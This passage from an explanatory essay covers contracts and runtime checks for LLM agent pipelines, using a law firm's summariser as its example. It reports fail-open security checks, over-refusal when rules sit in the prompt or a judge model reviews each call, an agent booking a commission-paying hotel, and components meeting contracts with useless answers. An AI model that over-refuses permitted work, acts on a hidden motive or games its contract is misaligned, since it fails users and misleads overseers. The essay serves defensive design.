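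In 82% of these places, code checked something both before and after the call, but only 5.3% met every condition on the independent list. The median place met a third of them. Enforcement was weakest for conditions on the model's output, 72% of which were missing or only partly enforced. In 27 of the systems, developers relied only on the prompt to enforce format rules that code could easily have checked, such as a limit on the length of a list.

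The 5.3% figure is strict, because one gap is enough to fail, and another analyst might have listed fewer conditions. But some of the gaps are plain mistakes. STORM, a system that writes research articles, asks a model whether a user's topic is suitable and requests "Yes." or "No." Its code rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so a lower-case "no" counts as approval. Gemini CLI, a programming assistant, has an optional check in which a model judges whether an action complies with a security policy. If the reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the code allows the action. A check that approves by default *fails open*. Its contract should also cover cases where no verdict arrives, and for a security policy the cautious choice is to block the action.

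### Matching one promise to the next requirement

A precondition covers the moment before a call. An *assume-guarantee contract* can cover everything a component relies on while it works, including what other components do. The component promises a result only if those assumptions hold. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use the standard definition. Let A be the set of behaviours in which the assumptions hold, G the set in which the guarantee holds, and M the set of behaviours the component can produce. The component satisfies the contract if

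M ⊆ G ∪ Ā,

where Ā is everything outside A. In other words, whenever the assumptions hold, so does the guarantee.

In one of their examples, an agent issues refunds under a contract. The contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisations and guarantees that the agent refunds only amounts within the authorised limit. If the service supplies the wrong limit and the agent follows it, the customer gets the wrong refund even though the agent has kept its contract. This distinction helps engineers decide which component to repair.

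Two contracts fit together when the upstream promise implies the downstream requirement. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, writes this as

Post_A ∧ H ⇒ P_B,

where Post_A is what component A guarantees when it finishes, H is a condition on the handover, and P_B is what component B requires.

Suppose the extractor's specification guarantees every liability clause it can read, while the summariser's requires every liability clause in the contract. The first condition doesn't imply the second, because a badly scanned annex may contain a clause the extractor can't read. The firm can fix this by changing the extractor's specification to also guarantee a list of any unreadable pages, and the summariser's to accept a set of clauses only if that list is empty. H adds the condition that nothing shortens the clauses or the list between the extractor and the summariser. Comparing the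 two specifications lets the firm find and fix this mismatch before any client's document goes through the chain.

Bhardwaj adds three further conditions. First, the formats must match. Second, the first agent's attempts to repair its errors must not break the second agent's requirements. In a test case about loans, one agent asks an applicant for data again, and the new data no longer meet the next agent's requirements. Third, the second agent's rules must not prohibit any action that the first agent's rules allow. Taken literally, this condition is too strict, because it would reject a chain in which the extractor may open client files and the summariser may not, which is a sensible precaution. The condition makes more sense for rules that apply to the whole chain.

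Components can also depend on each other in a loop. The law firm's checker relies on the summariser to produce summaries, and the summariser relies on the checker to return the bad ones. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes *circular* reasoning for such cases, in which each agent may assume that the others keep their obligations while it keeps its own. The promises don't rest solely on each other if each agent's next step relies only on what the others have already done, because the first agent to break its promise would then do so after the others had kept theirs.

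### Promises that hold with a stated probability

The logic so far treats a promise as something a component always keeps. A summariser that is right 90% of the time can't promise that every summary will be correct. It could promise to return some text every time, but that wouldn't help a client much. A useful promise has to state how often it holds.

Bhardwaj proposes a *behavioural contract* with four parts:

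C = (P, I, G, R).

P contains the preconditions, and I contains the conditions that must hold at every step. G contains rules about actions, such as a spending limit, and is different from the guarantee in the previous section. R contains the corrective steps to take after a violation. The rules in I and G are either *hard*, meaning one violation breaks the contract, or *soft*, meaning the agent may break them briefly if it then recovers.

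Let H(t) be the share of hard rules the agent keeps at step t, and S(t) the share of soft rules. The agent satisfies the contract with parameters (p, δ, k) over a session of T steps if, whenever the preconditions hold at the start,

P(H(t) = 1 at every step t) ≥ p

and

P(every time S(t) < 1 − δ, S(t′) ≥ 1 − δ for some t′ between t and min(t + k, T)) ≥ p.

The first line requires the agent to follow all the hard rules throughout the session with probability at least p. The second requires, also with probability at least p, that whenever the share of broken soft rules exceeds δ, the agent brings it back to δ or less within k steps.

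For example, suppose the summariser has five soft rules about style and length, δ is 0.2, and k is 2. It is allowed to break one of the five at any time. If its first draft breaks two, its second or third draft must break at most one. Recovery must happen before the session ends, so a final summary that breaks two rules fails however large k is.

These parameters are easy to misread. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes 1 − δ as a confidence level and k as the length of the period the promise covers. A caller who read the contract that way would expect something different from what the agent promised.

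Because p applies to a whole session, long sessions are demanding. An agent that keeps its rules with probability 0.99 at each of 100 independent steps gets through without a violation only 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37% of the time. Bhardwaj calculates that if the agent can repair 95% of its violations in time, the chance that none remains unrepaired is at least

1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 95%.

The first percentage counts only sessions with no violation, while the second also counts sessions in which the agent broke rules and recovered. Recovery is good enough when a draft is too long, but it doesn't help when the agent has paid the wrong person, so the 95% is relevant only to soft rules.

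The probability that a whole chain succeeds falls as the chain gets longer. For five agents that each keep their contracts with probability 0.95, and four handovers that each succeed with probability 0.98, Bhardwaj multiplies the probabilities to get 71%. If these events are not assumed to be independent, the chain's guaranteed minimum probability of success is 67%.

### A contract for the summariser

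The firm could now write a contract for its summariser. The figures below are invented, except for the 90% accuracy, which comes from the earlier example.

| Clause | Terms | Assumption it makes explicit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted input | All liability, indemnity and penalty clauses from an English-language commercial contract, with no unreadable pages; no shipping contracts | The extractor has delivered the right clauses, and all of them |
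| Reliability | The summary gives the right party, amount and conditions for every clause, with p = 0.87 | The summary is good enough to use |
| Evidence | Lawyers judged 360 of 400 test summaries correct | The firm's contracts resemble those in the test |
| Style | At most one of five soft rules broken (δ = 0.2), after at most two rewrites (k = 2) | The next reader can use the summary as it stands |
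| Version | One named model, prompt and group of settings; any change cancels the evidence | The behaviour behind the name hasn't changed |
| Expiry | Thirty days, renewable if lawyers find at least 85 of 100 recent summaries correct | Last month's accuracy still applies |
| Duty to decline | Return a reason instead of a summary when the input falls outside the accepted kinds; decline no more than 5% of accepted inputs | The summariser won't guess when it lacks what it needs |
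| Breach | Withhold a summary that fails a check in code, and send the contract to a lawyer; suspend the summariser if it fails renewal | Someone will notice a failure and act on it |

The interface contract guarantees 87% accuracy rather than 90% because a sample of 400 leaves some uncertainty. If lawyers find 360 of the 400 (90%) correct, the firm can be 95% confident that the true rate is at least about 87%. The interface contract excludes shipping contracts because the test contained too few of them to support a guarantee.

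One wrong summary doesn't prove a breach either, since a promise of 87% allows up to 13% of summaries to be wrong. The firm needs a rule for deciding when the promise has become implausible, and it can use the renewal test. A summariser that is still right 90% of the time would have about a 96% chance of passing, while one that had slipped to 80% would have about a 13% chance.

The version and expiry clauses follow Mittal's proposal for agent cards. A firm that rearranges its chain also needs new evidence, because the reliability floors that Bhardwaj and colleagues calculate don't apply to a different arrangement of components.

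The duty to decline only works if the contract counts a refusal as a legitimate result. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) includes qualified abstentions and referrals to a person in its set of acceptable outcomes. The 5% limit stops a summariser from satisfying the accuracy rules by declining everything. Since models judge their own limits poorly, the firm should base refusals on facts that code can check, such as the type of contract or the list of unreadable pages.

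The firm might also cap time and cost. *Agent Contracts* (2026) includes such limits, along with conservation laws for delegation under which, for example, an orchestrator with a budget of $10 could not promise $6 to each of two workers.

With this interface contract in place, the client who asked about late delivery would have got a different response. The extractor would have listed the scanned annex as unreadable, so the summariser would have refused to proceed and a lawyer would have read the annex. But this works only if the extractor detects that it can't read the page. If it classifies the annex as a blank sheet, it reports no unreadable pages and the summariser proceeds. The summariser hasn't broken its interface contract, because its requirement wasn't actually met, but the client still gets the wrong answer. To reduce that risk, the firm needs a separate check for completeness,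 such as comparing the extracted clauses with the legal contract's table of contents.

### Enforcing contracts while agents work

Xiao and colleagues built ContrAgent, which checks each of an agent's tool calls before it takes effect. Developers write rules about observable facts, such as which tool the agent has called, with what values and in what order. Software compiles each rule into a small state machine that tracks the run. Suppose the rules require approval before any refund and limit refunds to $42. If the agent has approval and proposes a $50 refund, ContrAgent blocks the call and tells the agent which rule it would have broken. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same run always gets the same result.

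They tested it on customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and healthcare, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. The rules permitted some tasks and prohibited others.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Prohibited tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | – |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
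| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

Putting the rules in the prompt made the agent refuse too often, especially when there were many rules. With ten or more, it completed only 18% of permitted tasks. A weaker agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, blocked only 45% of prohibited tasks when the rules were in its prompt. ContrAgent still blocked 98%, though the weaker agent completed fewer permitted tasks.

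These tasks suit ContrAgent because their rules concern approvals, limits and the order of steps, which all appear in tool calls. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 unsafe runs recorded from other agents, the same contracts caught about 75% of them. They attribute nearly all the misses to rules missing from the contracts, since correcting the system's reading of the most influential fact raised the share caught by only 0.3 percentage points. ContrAgent also can't detect when a summary misstates a clause, because it checks which tools the agent called, not the wording of the summary. It supervises one agent at a time, and combining contracts across several agents remains future work.

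Bhardwaj's own experiments provide less evidence about enforcement. Across 1,980 sessions with seven models, agents under contract followed between 88% and 100% of their hard rules. In the main comparison, the agents without a contract had never been told the rules, so the instructions alone could explain any difference between the groups. GPT-4o-mini, one of the seven models tested, also judged whether agents had followed the rules.

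The strictest form of enforcement requires a mathematical proof. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), an agent must attach to every tool call a machine-checkable proof that the call keeps the contract in every case the agreed model of the world allows. A small program checks the proof and carries out the call only if the proof is valid. In the paper's example, a travel agency's agent may spend up to €2,000 and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. It tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission but has no rating yet. No valid proof exists, so the program blocks the booking without having to detect the agent's motive.

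The guarantee holds even for a malicious agent, but it depends on the contract and on accurate descriptions of the tools. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement can't fix a contract with the wrong terms. Their paper also covers only one agent under one contract.

### Objections to contracts

Correctness is often impossible to write down, which is why the firm used a learned component. The contract above relies instead on lawyers' verdicts on a sample of summaries, and lawyers can disagree, so it doesn't solve this problem. The firm can still write partial rules. Code can check that every amount in the summary appears in a clause and that every clause number is accounted for. These rules can miss errors, but they are worth having because a summary that fails one needs attention.

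Another approach is to have a model judge what code can't. This adds new assumptions, including that the judge will notice the errors this particular summariser makes. A judge can also be too strict. In the results above, the agent with a second model completed barely a quarter of its permitted tasks. Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties agree in advance on a particular model and prompt whose verdict counts as the truth. In their travel contract, this model rates the hotels from photographs and reviews, and the agent can't get a better rating by asking again. That settles disputes between the parties, but the rating can still be wrong, and a family could end up in a bad hotel that the model rated 8.

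Checks also take time, although the computing time is usually small. In Paul and Nandy's system, type checks added 5 to 15 milliseconds at each connection, and checks on meaning added 80 to 150. Human review takes much longer. If a lawyer needs ten minutes to judge a summary, the original test of 400 summaries takes about 67 hours, and each monthly renewal takes another 17. A firm that handles thousands of contracts a month might accept that, but one that handles fifty would do better to have lawyers read every summary.

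The most awkward objection to contracts is that a component can satisfy one with a useless answer. For example, a summary that copies every clause contains all the right parties and amounts. Under an assume-guarantee contract, a component can return anything once an assumption has failed. The firm can add rules against the cases it foresees, such as a length limit, but Leoveanu-Condrei warns that contracts that are too strict make a system brittle, while ones that are too loose guarantee little.

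Useful answers can break a contract too. Xiao and colleagues replayed customer-service runs by Claude 3.7 and found that it completed 0% of tasks four times out of four without breaking any rule, in all three fields they tested. Nearly all its otherwise successful runs had broken a rule against sending the customer a message and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the figures rose to 59%, 26% and 19%. Contract writers therefore have to decide which violations are serious enough to stop the work, and Bhardwaj distinguishes hard rules from soft ones for this purpose.

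### More layers or fewer models

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single layer of checks, however good, can make an agent safe, because the necessary information arrives at different times. Their example is a robot that a caregiver sends to visit three rooms and bring water to anyone who needs it.

- Before the robot observes anything, a *user layer* can check whether its plan follows the caregiver's instructions and the home's policies.
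- Once it has sensor data, an *operational layer* can check whether conditions are ones in which the robot is certified to act. It might block a visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way.
- While the robot moves, a *functional layer* can check its speed and path.

Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. If U, O and F are the events that the three layers keep their guarantees, the chance that all three do is

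P(U) × P(O | U) × P(F | U and O).

This calculation needs no assumption of independence. It does require someone to measure the later layers on plans that the earlier ones have passed.

The argument about timing is convincing, because no check on a written plan can reveal that someone will later step into the corridor. This means some checks must happen late, but it doesn't show that they must belong to three separately certified layers. Bensalem and colleagues accept that a single component could reproduce the three stages internally, although they think this hides the boundaries between the stages. The third layer also has little to do in a system that only reads and writes documents. The proposal is a position paper with no experiment, and it leaves systems of several agents as an open problem.

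A simpler system has fewer interfaces to specify. Every handover needs a promise, a matching requirement and evidence for both, and a firm that removes the handover no longer needs any of them. Kim, Gu and colleagues measured losses in a planning game, and Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues traced losses to a handover. Both findings support simplifying the system, but neither study compared a simpler system with a chain that had good contracts, which might have prevented some of those losses.

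These positions conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns the number of checks and the other the number of models. A single model that reads the contract and writes the summary can also be checked at several stages, but it may leave no intermediate output to inspect unless the firm requires one. When the extractor passes a list of clauses to a separate summariser, a lawyer or a program can inspect that list, and the firm can tell which component made a mistake.

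If the law firm merged its extractor and summariser, it could delete the requirement that the extractor deliver all the clauses. It would still have to state which contracts the combined model accepts, how often it is right, what evidence supports these claims, which version they apply to and how long they remain valid.
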